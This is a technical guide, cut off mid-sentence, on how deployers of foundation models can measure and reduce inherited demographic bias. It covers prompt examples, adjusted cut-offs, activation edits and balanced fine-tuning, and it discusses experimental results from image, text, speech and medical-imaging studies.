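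These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the effect sizes may not hold for current ones. But the experiment is a strong reason to repeat the audit after every prompt edit, even one unrelated to race or gender.

### Balancing the examples in the prompt

A deployer that can't train the model can still show it labeled examples, and can balance them as it would a training set. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, did this with GPT-4o-mini on three public datasets. The model had to predict whether people in census records earned over $50,000, whether criminal defendants would reoffend, and whether credit customers would default. Each prompt held 16 examples. In the balanced version, half came from the disadvantaged group and half had the favourable label. (Group and label could still go together within the 16.)

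The table gives the selection-rate gaps in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Task | No examples | 16 random examples | 16 balanced examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 26.2 | 14.5 | 15.6 |
| Income, by race | 21.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Reoffending, by sex | 23.6 | 21.3 | 1.5 |
| Reoffending, by race | 60.8 | 39.3 | 55.1 |
| Credit default, by sex | 8.7 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Credit default, by age | 1.8 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

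Balanced examples produced a smaller gap than no examples in five of the six tasks, but a smaller gap than random examples in only two. Most of the benefit seems to come from having examples at all, with one striking exception (reoffending by sex) that three runs can't fully explain. Balanced examples also lowered accuracy on the credit tasks, from 78% to 71% in one case and 68% in the other.

Earlier studies reported better results for this method. Li and colleagues attribute much of the difference to those studies' test sets, which had equal numbers of each group and label. When Li and colleagues tested the same prompts on income data, the average selection-rate gap between the sexes was 7.4 points on a balanced test set and 16.2 on a natural sample, while the average error-rate gap was nearly the same, at 7.8 and 8.1. This is expected, because selection rates depend on the share of high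 earners in each group, and balancing the test set makes those shares equal. A deployer can balance the examples it uses to teach the model, but it should therefore test on the mix of people it expects to serve.

Li and colleagues corrected the full training sets for bias with standard methods, then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B on them. Selection-rate gaps averaged 42% lower than with examples from the same data in the prompt. Fine-tuning cost about $8 and took about an hour per task and strategy, and the machine they used had a single graphics card. Even so, the tuned models were not significantly fairer than conventional classifiers, such as logistic regression with a bias correction, in any of 18 comparisons. A deployer with tabular data may therefore not need a foundation model.

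### Moving the cut-off

Many products turn a score into a decision using a cut-off, which the deployer controls even if it controls nothing else. Suppose a tool invites everyone who scores 70 or more, and qualified applicants from Group B tend to score a few points lower than equally qualified applicants from Group A. Lowering the cut-off for Group B to 66 might give qualified people in both groups the same chance of being invited. If the model outputs only yes or no, the deployer can prompt it for a score instead, then audit the scores.

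Li and colleagues tested the adjustment on conventional classifiers, but it can be applied to any model's outputs. Before the adjustment, the classifiers were 84.9% accurate on the income data. Their selection rates for men and women differed by 18.1 percentage points, and their true and false positive rates differed by an average of 8.6 points.

| Adjustment | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap | Average error-rate gap |
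|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 18.1 | 8.6 |
| Change decisions to equalise error rates | 82.6% | 10.5 | 2.6 |
| Change borderline decisions to equalise selection | 77.6% | 3.6 | 11.8 |

Each method improved the measure it targeted, but the one that targeted selection rates made the error rates less equal. The deployer therefore has to decide which measure matters before changing anything. The conflict isn't always this sharp. For example, in predictions of reoffending, both methods reduced both gaps between the sexes from more than 25 points to less than 6.

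Using a separate cut-off for each group has two drawbacks. The software needs to know each person's group at the moment of decision, which raises legal questions. Separate cut-offs also don't change how the model ranks people within a group. If the model scores Group B almost at random because its training data included few such people, a lower cut-off will admit more of them without making the model better at identifying the qualified ones.

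### Training a classifier on frozen features

If the supplier returns embeddings, the deployer can balance real training data, but only to train a small model of its own. In this method, called frozen-feature training, the deployer trains a new classifier on the embeddings and leaves the foundation model unchanged. Basu, Mallick and Babu tested it on photographs of birds in *Mitigating Biases in Blackbox Feature Extractors for Image Classification Tasks* (2024). In the 4,795 training images, most waterbirds appear over water and most land birds over land, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background. The researchers measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the classifier did worst.

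| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ResNet-18 | Worst-group accuracy, ViT-H |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 38.9% | 88.0% |
| All exceptions removed, so background always matches bird | 18.2% | 80.1% |
| Groups balanced | 83.6% | 92.4% |

Balancing greatly improved ResNet-18, a small older model, but made only a modest difference to the much larger ViT-H, whose features already represented the birds well. The larger model was no safer in general, however. When Basu and colleagues used it to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men are rare, its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Performance depends on how clearly the frozen features represent the thing to predict compared with the misleading cue, which a deployer can find out only by testing the model on its own task.

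Balancing by group requires group labels, which many deployers lack. Basu and colleagues also developed a training method that doesn't need them. They first trained a small network on the embeddings to exaggerate its reliance on easy cues, then clustered the images by how that network represented them. An image whose label was rare in its cluster was probably an exception, such as a blond man among blond women. They then trained a second network under a rule that required clearer separation for those images. With ResNet-18, this raised worst-group accuracy on blond hair from 27.2% to 81.6%. The method still needed a small balanced set of images to choose the final model, and they warn that if the correction fails, the exaggerated bias could remain.

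A deployer can also change the inputs sent to the model. *Universal Debiased Editing on Foundation Models for Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a computed noise pattern to medical images to mask the pixels that correlate with a sensitive attribute.

### Editing the model's activations

With open weights, a deployer can change how the model processes a prompt. A language model represents each token at every layer as a long list of numbers called activations. After seeing prompts fail, Karvonen and Marks looked for the part of those activations that corresponds to race or gender and neutralised it.

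They ran each model on short invented scenarios in which only the person's race or gender varied, and averaged the activations for each group at each layer. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives a direction that separates the two groups. Before using it, they divided each number by its usual spread and scaled the result to length one. Call this direction *u*. The product *v* · *u* shows how far along the direction any activation *v* lies, and *b* is the point halfway between the two groups' averages. While the model runs, the edit replaces each activation with

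*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*.

For example, if inputs with White names averaged 3 along the race direction and inputs with Black names averaged 1, *b* would be the midpoint, 2. The edit would move an applicant at 2.8 and an applicant at 1.1 both to 2, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Karvonen and Marks applied this edit for race and gender together, at every layer and every token.

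The edit brought every gap below 2.5 percentage points, and most below 1, in the four open-weight models tested. This is more impressive because the directions came from simple scenarios, while the test used real résumés with realistic company context. The edit also reduced bias that removing names from applications would have left in place. When the résumés gave no names but mentioned membership of a college's alumni network, the unedited models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

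The side effects varied by model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1 points, Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5, Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. In settings without bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8%. The Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers when the researchers tried the simpler step of setting the race and gender component to zero instead of moving activations to the midpoint.

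The edit requires open weights because the deployer has to record activations at every layer to find the directions, then overwrite the activations while the model runs. An interface that returns only text or final embeddings allows neither. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini showed the same bias as the open models, but Karvonen and Marks could not apply the edit to them. A supplier could in principle offer the edit as a setting.

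It is too early to treat this edit as a standard fix. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, who used a related method to remove race information from two smaller models. It cut the bias by only about half, and the correction transferred poorly between prompts. Karvonen and Marks's own résumé tests covered only Black and White candidates and only men and women, and mostly left out detailed job descriptions. They also didn't compare the edit with fine-tuning on balanced data, so we don't know which would work better for a deployer with open weights. The edit is quick to try, though, and the deployer can measure its effect with the same paired audit that revealed the gap.

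### What to ask the supplier for

A deployer that can't see the training data can still ask for information that helps it choose and maintain a remedy:

- Evaluation results by group, on tasks close to the deployer's own. The useful form is counts, prompts and error rates for each group, which the deployer can compare with its own audit.
- Documentation of the languages and groups the model handles badly, and of any training against bias after pretraining. In the EU, a deployer can make the request under the code of practice if the supplier has signed it.
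- The public summary of training content that EU law requires. It can show that a language or type of source is scarce, but like OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, it may say nothing about groups of people.
- A fixed, dated version of the model, and a contractual period of notice before it changes or closes.

An instruction, a cut-off or a tuned set of weights that works on GPT-4.1 may not work on its replacement. Deployers therefore have to repeat their audit each time a supplier forces them to change models, and they need notice to do it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, but it announced the January shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. It also scheduled its Evals dashboard, where customers could run tests, to close on 30 November 2026, so deployers should keep their audit cases and results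 on their own systems.

The table matches each level of access to the remedies it adds.

| Access | Remedies it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Another model; anti-bias instructions; examples in the prompt; adjusted cut-offs | Small changes to a prompt can undo its effect, and separate cut-offs require each person's group |
| Embeddings | A classifier trained on balanced data; edited inputs | The features themselves stay as they are |
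| Hosted fine-tuning | Training the model on balanced data | The host limits the methods and decides when the tuned model ends |
| Downloadable weights | Any form of fine-tuning; activation edits | The deployer needs the skill and computing power to do the work |

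## Judging whether balanced data can remove an inherited bias

A deployer who can fine-tune a model must decide whether a balanced training set is worth building. Collecting and labeling examples takes time, and the inherited bias may remain after training. Researchers have tested balanced fine-tuning on images, text and speech, with conflicting results. A model with only two weights can explain much of the disagreement.

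### How a bias survives training

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) explains the problem using a linear model, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. The example below uses invented numbers.

Suppose a tool scores job applications on two features. The first, *x*<sub>1</sub>, is +1 if the applicant has relevant experience and −1 if not. The second, *x*<sub>2</sub>, is a group cue, which is +1 for a sign of Group A, −1 for a sign of Group B, and 0 if the application contains neither. The score is *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, and the tool invites anyone who scores above zero. Pretraining has left the weights at (1, 2), so the group cue counts twice as much as experience. An experienced applicant with a Group B cue scores 1 − 2 = −1 and is rejected.

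Fine-tuning compares each score with a target, here +1 for "invite" and −1 for "reject", and then changes the weights:

new *w* = old *w* − η × (score − target) × *x*.

The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the step size. The formula multiplies *x* by a single number, so the change in the weights is always a multiple of the input. If a feature is zero in every training example, its weight never changes.

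Suppose the deployer tries to be fair by removing every group cue from its past applications before training. The inputs are then (1, 0) with a target of +1 and (−1, 0) with a target of −1. The tool already gives these scores, so its error on the deployer's data is zero and training changes nothing. The group weight is still 2, so the tool will reject experienced Group B applicants as soon as real applications contain the cue.

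The result differs if the set contains equal numbers of all four combinations of experience and group, and its labels depend only on experience.

| Input | Target | Score | Score − target | (Score − target) × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | 3 | 2 | (2, 2) |
| (1, −1) | +1 | −1 | −2 | (−2, 2) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 2 | (−2, 2) |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −3 | −2 | (2, 2) |

The average of the last column is (0, 2). With a learning rate of 0.1, one round of training moves the weights from (1, 2) to (1, 1.8). Each later round reduces the group weight by another 10%. After seven rounds, the group weight is below 1 and the tool decides every case correctly. After 22 rounds, it is below 0.2.

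A fine-tuning set can also remove only part of a bias. Suppose the tool adds a constant to every score, starting at zero, and is trained on Group B alone, whose scores are all 2 points too low. Training raises the constant to 1 and lowers the group weight to 1, which corrects Group B's scores but still leaves Group A's 2 points too high. The gap between otherwise identical applicants from the two groups falls from 4 points to 2, and a test on Group B alone would show no problem.

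Real models have far more features than this, often more than the deployer has examples. Salman and colleagues point out that some combinations of features are then always missing from the examples, and a linear model's weights keep their old values along those combinations. Large networks aren't linear, though, because changing one layer alters the next layer's input. The argument shows how a bias can survive fine-tuning, but experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

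### Planted and natural biases in image models

Salman and colleagues began with a bias they could control. They pasted a yellow square onto some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset, and then adapted it to other tasks using images without squares. To measure the bias, they pasted the square onto test images that the adapted model had classified correctly and counted how many it then got wrong.

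The square still caused errors on the new tasks, and it caused more with frozen-feature training, which trains only a new final layer, than with full fine-tuning. The number of squares in the pretraining data did not clearly affect how much bias transferred. Most of these tests used ResNet-18, and the other kinds of network tested seemed more resistant under full fine-tuning.

They then pasted squares at random onto the fine-tuning images of every class, so that the square no longer predicted the class. This removed the bias when they fine-tuned the whole network, but only part of it when they kept the features frozen. The final layer can't have carried the bias over, since the researchers had replaced it with a randomly initialized one. Some of the frozen features probably responded to both dogs and yellow squares, so a new final layer could not use them to distinguish the two.

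Two further tests used biases closer to real ones. In one, the researchers pretrained a model to tell dogs from cats on photographs in which dogs, but not cats, always appeared with people. They then fine-tuned it on photographs of 485 dogs and 485 cats without people. Both kinds of training left the model strongly biased toward answering "dog" when a person appeared. As with the stripped job applications, the fine-tuning data contained nothing that could correct the mistake.

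The other test is more troubling for data balancing. The model had to sort photographs of celebrities into "old" and "young". Its pretraining set had 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women, so 80% of the old people were men and 80% of the young people were women. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 new faces, in one version with 2,500 from each of the four groups. The main text gives only frozen-feature results for this task, but the appendix shows that the bias also persisted after full fine-tuning, even with the balanced set. The model still relied on sex more than one pretrained on balanced data.

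Full fine-tuning on balanced data removed the effect of a yellow square but not that of sex. One plausible reason is that the square is a single pattern unrelated to any real task, while the signs of sex are spread over the whole face and overlap with signs of age. Grey hair or heavy make-up may be evidence of both. Training can't simply push the weight on such a feature to zero, because it helps the model reach the right answer. The result doesn't hold for all photographs of faces, since Wang and Russakovsky found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning set could correct an inherited bias.

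Salman and colleagues also looked for biases that nobody had planted or exaggerated. ImageNet has a class for chain-link fences, and a model pretrained on it tends to predict that class for images with a chain-like pattern. They fine-tuned such a model on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, none of them fences. When they laid a chain pattern over the test images, the model's predictions were heavily concentrated in one class. A model trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch was unaffected.

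### Imbalance in the data and in the weights

In *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) distinguish two imbalances that affect a fine-tuned model. Data imbalance is in the fine-tuning set, where the deployer can measure it. Parameter imbalance is in the pretrained weights and comes from what was common or rare in the pretraining data, which the deployer can't see. They studied classes of objects and scenes, not groups of people, but a deployer with few examples of a group faces the same two imbalances.

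They used three versions of CLIP, a model that links images with text. The versions share a design but had different pretraining data. The researchers froze the pretrained weights and trained small added modules on image collections in which some classes have many examples and others very few. To correct the data imbalance they used logit adjustment, a relative of reweighting. In its simplest form, it subtracts from each class's score the logarithm of that class's share of the fine-tuning set:

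adjusted score = score − log P(class).

If a set has 100 times as many kitchens as igloos, the correction lowers the score for "kitchen" by the natural log of 100, or about 4.6 points, relative to "igloo". The researchers built an equivalent correction into the training.

This largely evened out accuracy between classes that were common and rare in the fine-tuning set, but not between those that were common and rare in pretraining. The researchers had to use the model's behaviour to estimate which classes were common or rare in pretraining. Classes that were rare in both had the lowest accuracy.

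Fine-tuning removed much of the suppliers' influence on the three versions of CLIP, but rebalancing removed no more. Before fine-tuning, the accuracy of two of the versions differed by 10.4 percentage points on the average class of scene. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the difference by about two-thirds, to 3.2 points, and fine-tuning with the correction for imbalance cut it to 3.5. Rebalancing also did very little to the model's internal features, and nearly all its benefit came from the classifier on top. When the researchers classified ImageNet pictures by their nearest neighbours among those features, accuracy on the rarest classes rose only from 66.1% to 66.4% with rebalancing.

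Chen and colleagues acknowledge that frozen weights are bound to preserve some of the supplier's imbalance. Their result may therefore not apply to full fine-tuning. They suggest that deployers who can't change the weights combine several foundation models, which have different weaknesses. Merging the predictions of all three CLIP versions raised accuracy on the rarest ImageNet classes from 71.5% with the original CLIP alone to 75.0%, but it requires the deployer to run three models.

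Training only the last part of a model can still reduce bias, as it did with Basu and colleagues' bird photographs. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) describes a chest X-ray system in which replacing a network's final layer with a different kind of classifier made results fairer across sex, age and race. The replacement did as well as or better than retraining the whole model with reweighting or other standard corrections, and it used a fraction of the computation.

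### Why resampling did little for text classifiers

The best-known test on text suggests that bias comes mainly from the fine-tuning data, yet balancing that data hardly helped. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, for two tasks. In one, the model read an online biography and chose the person's occupation from 28 options. The researchers removed the pronouns from more than 400,000 biographies. For each occupation, they divided the true positive rate for biographies that had used "she" by the rate for those that had used "he".

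In the other task, the model judged whether comments from Wikipedia discussion pages were toxic. The researchers looked at 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim". Their measure was how often the model wrongly flagged harmless comments containing a term, relative to how often it wrongly flagged harmless comments in general. (Their printed formula counts missed toxic comments instead, but their explanation makes clear that they mean wrongful flagging.)

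The researchers first added random noise to the pretrained model's word representations, applied a debiasing method to them, or skipped pretraining and started from random weights. None of this changed the final result of the occupation task much. Even without pretraining, the gaps across the 28 occupations had a correlation of 0.93 with the original gaps. The model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a "he" biography as from a "she" biography, however strongly they debiased it. The toxicity task depended more on pretraining. Without it, the correlation was 0.64 and the typical bias was somewhat smaller, but the largest biases remained and accuracy fell from 94% to 67%.

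If a model with no pretraining ends up with the same gaps, the gaps must come largely from the task and its data. To check this, the researchers ran a regression, which estimates how strongly each of several factors goes with an outcome. In simplified form it was

log(true positive ratio) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × (pretrained bias) + β<sub>2</sub> × (share of "she" biographies).

A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of "she" biographies was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio. A drop in pretrained bias as large as the one debiasing produced for nurses was associated with a rise of only 0.5%. For the unmodified model, pretrained bias alone explained 3% of the variation in the ratio, and adding the share of "she" biographies raised this to 50%. In the toxicity task, adding the share of an identity term's mentions that were toxic raised the figure from 7% to 29%, which left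 much of the variation unexplained.

The researchers therefore deleted biographies of the more common sex in each occupation until there were as many "she" biographies as "he" biographies, which also removed the link between sex and occupation. The gaps before and after balancing had a correlation of 0.94, and they stayed about the same size at every level of resampling.

A factor can predict an outcome well without being a useful way to change it, if both have the same cause. In occupations with few women, women and men may also describe their work differently, or do different work under the same title. A female surgeon's biography might focus on patient care and teaching, in words that are more common in nurses' biographies. The share of women predicts the gap because such differences are likely where the share is low. But deleting some of the men's biographies to raise that share doesn't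 change the wording of the rest or give the model new examples of female surgeons. Steed and colleagues similarly call the share a proxy for bias in the data, because resampling doesn't change the sentences in which words appear.

In the two-weight example, the group cue had no bearing on the right answer, so balanced data steadily reduced its weight. But in a biography, a word that hints at sex may also be real evidence of the person's occupation, so training may preserve the model's reliance on it.

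The toxicity experiment failed for a different reason. The researchers removed comments that mentioned identity terms, hoping to break the link between those terms and toxicity. The pattern of wrongful flagging still had a correlation of 0.99 with the original when they removed only the toxic comments, and 0.93 when they removed every comment with an identity term. Their model classed the word "gay" on its own as toxic. RoBERTa had probably picked up the association from abusive writing on the web, and a fine-tuning set without the word gave it no errors to learn from. The same deletion worked on a model without pretraining, where the correlation fell to 0.09. Adding harmless comments that use these terms would be a more promising approach, because they would show the pretrained model where it was wrong.

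Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated both tasks at the bank Wells Fargo with BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa. Equalising the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies again did not change the gaps. They then found the words whose internal representations in BERT were closest to those of "he" and "she", checked by hand that these words were related to gender, and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. After fine-tuning on the edited text, the gap was smaller in every occupation. This is good evidence that the bias came from the wording, although their abstract makes this less clear by stating that slight changes in how often words occur together have a significant effect.

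The researchers also chose words to delete without knowing anyone's sex. They gave each word a "femaleness" score, based on where it lies along a line between pairs of male and female words. Deleting the words with high scores reduced the gaps about as much. The average score of the words in a biography was enough to identify the person's sex with 96% accuracy, so removing pronouns alone had done very little to hide it. A deployer that copies this method should check how it affects the model's accuracy, and would probably have to delete the same words from the texts its product receives.

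### Speech models on nearly balanced data

Speech recognition is a useful comparison because the two sexes can read the same sentences, so differences in wording matter less. In *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn’t a One-Size-Fits-All*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two versions of Whisper-small, an open speech model from OpenAI. They trained one on recordings from the Fair-Speech collection without balancing them by sex, and the other on equal numbers of recordings from men and women. They tested both on new speakers from Fair-Speech and on other collections, including CognoSpeak, which contains clinical interviews. The table gives the word error rate, roughly the share of words the model gets wrong.

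| Model | Fair-Speech, women | Fair-Speech, men | Gap in points | CognoSpeak, women | CognoSpeak, men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 7.1% | 15.2% | 8.2 | 20.1% | 21.1% | 1.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.2% | 8.4% | 3.2 | 43.6% | 42.2% | 1.4 |
| Balanced fine-tuning | 5.7% | 10.1% | 4.4 | 16.6% | 17.5% | 1.0 |

On Fair-Speech, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the gap more than balanced fine-tuning did. On the clinical interviews, ordinary fine-tuning doubled the error rate for everyone, while balanced fine-tuning improved on the original model. The researchers conclude that balanced fine-tuning generalizes better to new settings.

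The experiment provides little support for that conclusion because the two versions were trained on almost the same data. The original training set had 9,639 recordings of men and 11,537 of women, so the researchers could balance it by leaving out 9% of the recordings. The training settings, however, were very different. The balanced version used a learning rate 100 times lower, which changes the pretrained weights much less and could easily explain both its smaller improvement on Fair-Speech and its better results elsewhere. A fair test would have used the same settings for both versions.

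Fine-tuning on data that nobody has deliberately balanced can more than halve a gap between groups, but it doesn't always. *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* (2026) tested other pretrained speech models and found that fine-tuning them for speech recognition improved overall accuracy but had a negligible effect on bias between groups of speakers.

*Balanced Fine-Tuning Is Not Enough*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes fine-tuning two kinds of speech model on balanced data to predict a speaker's gender, ethnicity or economic class. Precision (how often the model is right when it names a group) and recall (the share of that group's members it finds) could still differ sharply between groups. The researchers then trained the models to rely less on features associated with the groups on which they performed badly. This nearly closed the gaps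 for gender but only partly closed them for ethnicity and economic class.

The correct answer in these tasks was group membership, so the study doesn't test whether balancing can stop a model from using group membership as a shortcut when it predicts something else. The researchers also leave open whether the uneven accuracy came from pretraining or fine-tuning. The result is still a warning that equal numbers of examples don't guarantee equal accuracy, since some groups may be harder for the model to recognise.

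### Mixed results in medical imaging

Hospitals and their software suppliers often start from a pretrained model because they have few labeled scans. The most direct test of balancing in this setting is Sun, Zou and colleagues' *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025). They assembled 1,200 chest X-rays, 200 for each of six diseases, with nearly equal numbers of younger men, older men, younger women and older women. They fine-tuned several medical versions of CLIP on 70% of the images.

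The researchers' main fairness measure was the average gap between groups in true and false positive rates. Full fine-tuning on the balanced set cut the gap between the sexes from 2.9% to 1.4% for a model called GLoRIA but raised it from 2.3% to 6.8% for MedCLIP. The researchers conclude that the effect depends mainly on the model. That may be true, but the test set had only about 240 images, or about 20 of each sex for each disease. Classifying one more image correctly would change a group's true positive rate for that disease by about 5 points, so a change as small as GLoRIA's could easily be chance.

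In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) had much more data, though on only one disease. They trained a network to detect COVID-19 in chest scans and measured its performance in ten groups defined by sex and age. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance.

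| Training | Average score | Worst group's score |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real images | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| A balanced subset of the real images | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 40,000 balanced synthetic images, then 585 real ones | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Cutting the real data down to a balanced subset barely helped the worst-performing group and lowered average performance, much as deleting biographies had not helped in Steed and colleagues' study. An extra stage of training before fine-tuning worked far better. It used computer-generated scans, with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age group and diagnosis.

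When the synthetic images in that extra stage copied the uneven patient mix of the real ones, the final score was about 0.12 lower than with a balanced mix. The gap was roughly the same whether the later fine-tuning used 1% of the real images or all of them. This is some of the strongest evidence that an early imbalance can outlast later training. It is also encouraging for deployers, who can add a balanced stage between the supplier's pretraining and the final fine-tuning. But the gains in the table may be too optimistic. The image generator seems to have been trained on the same real scans used as the test set, so the synthetic images could have leaked information about the test. This problem should affect both synthetic mixes, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the comparison with real data.

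A balanced mix isn't always the most accurate choice when examples are scarce. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned models on equal-sized sets of younger patients, older patients, or both. They scored how well each model ranked patients with a disease above those without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one task, finding enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, a specialist X-ray model trained with 100 positive examples scored 0.54 on mixed ages, 0.60 on younger patients only and about 0.64 on older patients only. With 500 positive examples, neither single-age set was significantly better than the mixed one.

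A second task, detecting diabetic eye disease, showed no significant difference at 100 positive examples, but the mixed set beat the older-only set at 300. These are overall scores, so they don't show which mix was fairest. The margins of error also leave out random variation between training runs, which can be considerable with so few examples. A deployer with only 100 positive cases should be wary of relying heavily on a single comparison between mixes.

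Checking how easily race can be read from a model's internal features may not tell a deployer in advance whether the model will be unfair. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, tested this on Rad-DINO, a chest X-ray model, with its weights frozen. Race was harder to read from its early layers than from its late ones, yet classifiers built on the early layers had some of the largest gaps between groups. A more powerful classifier improved accuracy on all eight diagnoses but narrowed the gaps on some and widened them on others. The supplier's model also doesn't reliably show which group will do worse after adaptation. In tests of CLIP, *From Global to Local* (2025) found that a model that did better on images of lighter-skinned people before adaptation did not necessarily do so afterwards.

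### When to expect balancing to work

Balancing is most likely to work when the bias is a shortcut that fails on some of the deployer's own examples. The fine-tuning set must include the group cue with every label, and something else in the input must determine the right answer. It also helps if the deployer can change all the weights. If the deployer can't, it should check whether the frozen features separate the cue from the real evidence. Training a small classifier on a balanced sample is one way to check, and it takes little compute.

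If the cue that triggers a bias is missing from the fine-tuning set, balancing the rest of the data will probably not help. A set with no African American English contains nothing that would train a model to treat that dialect differently, even if the set has equal numbers of men and women. The same problem arises if a deployer removes names before training but the finished product will receive them as input. Deployers should therefore check what their real inputs contain before deciding what to remove from the training data.

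Resampling works poorly when the groups' examples differ in content, as the biographies did. The deployer then has to edit the examples' wording or add cases that contradict the model's assumption. Resampling also works poorly when a group has too few examples. Deleting other groups' examples equalizes the counts but teaches the model nothing new about the scarce group. If that group was also scarce in pretraining, some of the gap between groups is likely to remain even after the deployer adds more examples of it.

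Balancing the data also doesn't correct unfair labels. If past managers rejected good applicants from one group, a dataset with the same share of "invite" labels in each group can still train the model to reject the wrong people within that group.

Few deployers will know which of these cases they are in, so a small pilot makes sense before they pay for a full dataset. The pilot needs two fine-tuned models, one trained on balanced data and one on the same number of ordinary examples, with the same learning rate and several runs of each. Without the ordinary version, the deployer could credit balancing with an improvement that any fine-tuning would have produced, as ordinary fine-tuning did for Whisper on Fair-Speech. The deployer can then run the paired audit on both models and test them on inputs that contain little except the cue, such as the single word "gay" in a toxicity filter. If the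 balanced model still reacts to the bare cue, the inherited association has survived, and more data of the same kind may not remove it.

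## Setting the proportions and size of the fine-tuning set

A deployer that decides to balance its data must choose how far to shift the proportions and how many examples to use. The most encouraging evidence comes from Wang and Russakovsky, who varied both in image experiments and measured how much inherited bias remained.

### When an inherited bias carries over

The researchers first made a deliberately biased model. They trained a network to tell men from women in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, so that its features carried a lot of information about sex. For comparison, they trained three other networks to detect hats, bangs or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all four to recognise 11 other attributes, using 1,024 images each time, and measured the gap in false positive rates between women and men.

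For seven of the 11 attributes, starting from the sex classifier led to no larger a gap than starting from the most biased of the other three networks. The gap was larger for the other four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags).

The correlation level in the fine-tuning data, measured here as women's share of the people with the attribute, partly explains how much the biased starting point mattered. It mattered more when the attribute was more closely associated with one sex, and also when the attribute was harder to see. The researchers measured this difficulty by training a network on images in which sex and the attribute always occurred together, then checking which of the two it had learned better. Eyeglasses are easier to learn than sex, while a slightly open mouth is harder. Both effects were statistically significant, but their sizes are uncertain because the analysis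 had only 22 observations.

The number of fine-tuning examples matters too. For earrings, the biased and unbiased starting points gave similar gaps from about 512 images, but for eye bags this took about 4,096. More data did not always help. On COCO photographs that the researchers selected for a strong link between objects and sex, increasing the set from 1,000 to 10,000 images made the starting point matter more. They suspect the link was so strong that continuing to rely on it improved the model's performance.

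### How far to move the proportions

In the next experiment, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags in the test set, so eye bags were associated with men. The researchers kept the test set the same and changed the correlation level of the fine-tuning set, either by simulating the collection of new images while keeping the total at 1,024 or by reweighting the images they had.

The table shows the results for MoCo, a network pretrained without labels. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random image with eye bags than to a random image without them. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The gap is the false positive rate for men minus the rate for women, so 0.46 means 46 percentage points.

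| Correlation level in fine-tuning | AUC, new images | Gap, new images | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.892 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.886 | 0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.17 |

With new images, a level of 40% nearly closed the gap. Each 10-point step reduced the gap by about 0.2, so a fully balanced set might have overshot and produced more false positives for women. With only 128 images, the researchers needed larger shifts to reduce the gap.

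The result was similar for chairs in COCO photographs, using 5,000 images. A network pretrained on pictures of places was more accurate than MoCo (an AUC of 0.84 against 0.81) but more biased. Changing the correlation level from 20% to 40% kept its AUC at 0.84 and cut its gap from 0.024 to 0.002. A deployer may therefore be able to choose the more accurate model and correct its bias through the fine-tuning data. However, the gaps were small to begin with, and the pattern across correlation levels was less regular than for faces.

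All these experiments used ResNet50, an older image architecture, and trained all its layers. A deployer that can train only a final layer, or that uses a much larger model, may see less improvement. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze layers, but Salman and colleagues also found persistent bias in one face task after fine-tuning all layers.

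### Collecting examples or reweighting them

Suppose a deployer has 400 photographs, half of women and half of men. Of the 200 people with eye bags, 40 are women and 160 are men, so the correlation level is 20%. To raise it to 30% by collecting more women with eye bags, the deployer needs *x* new photographs, where

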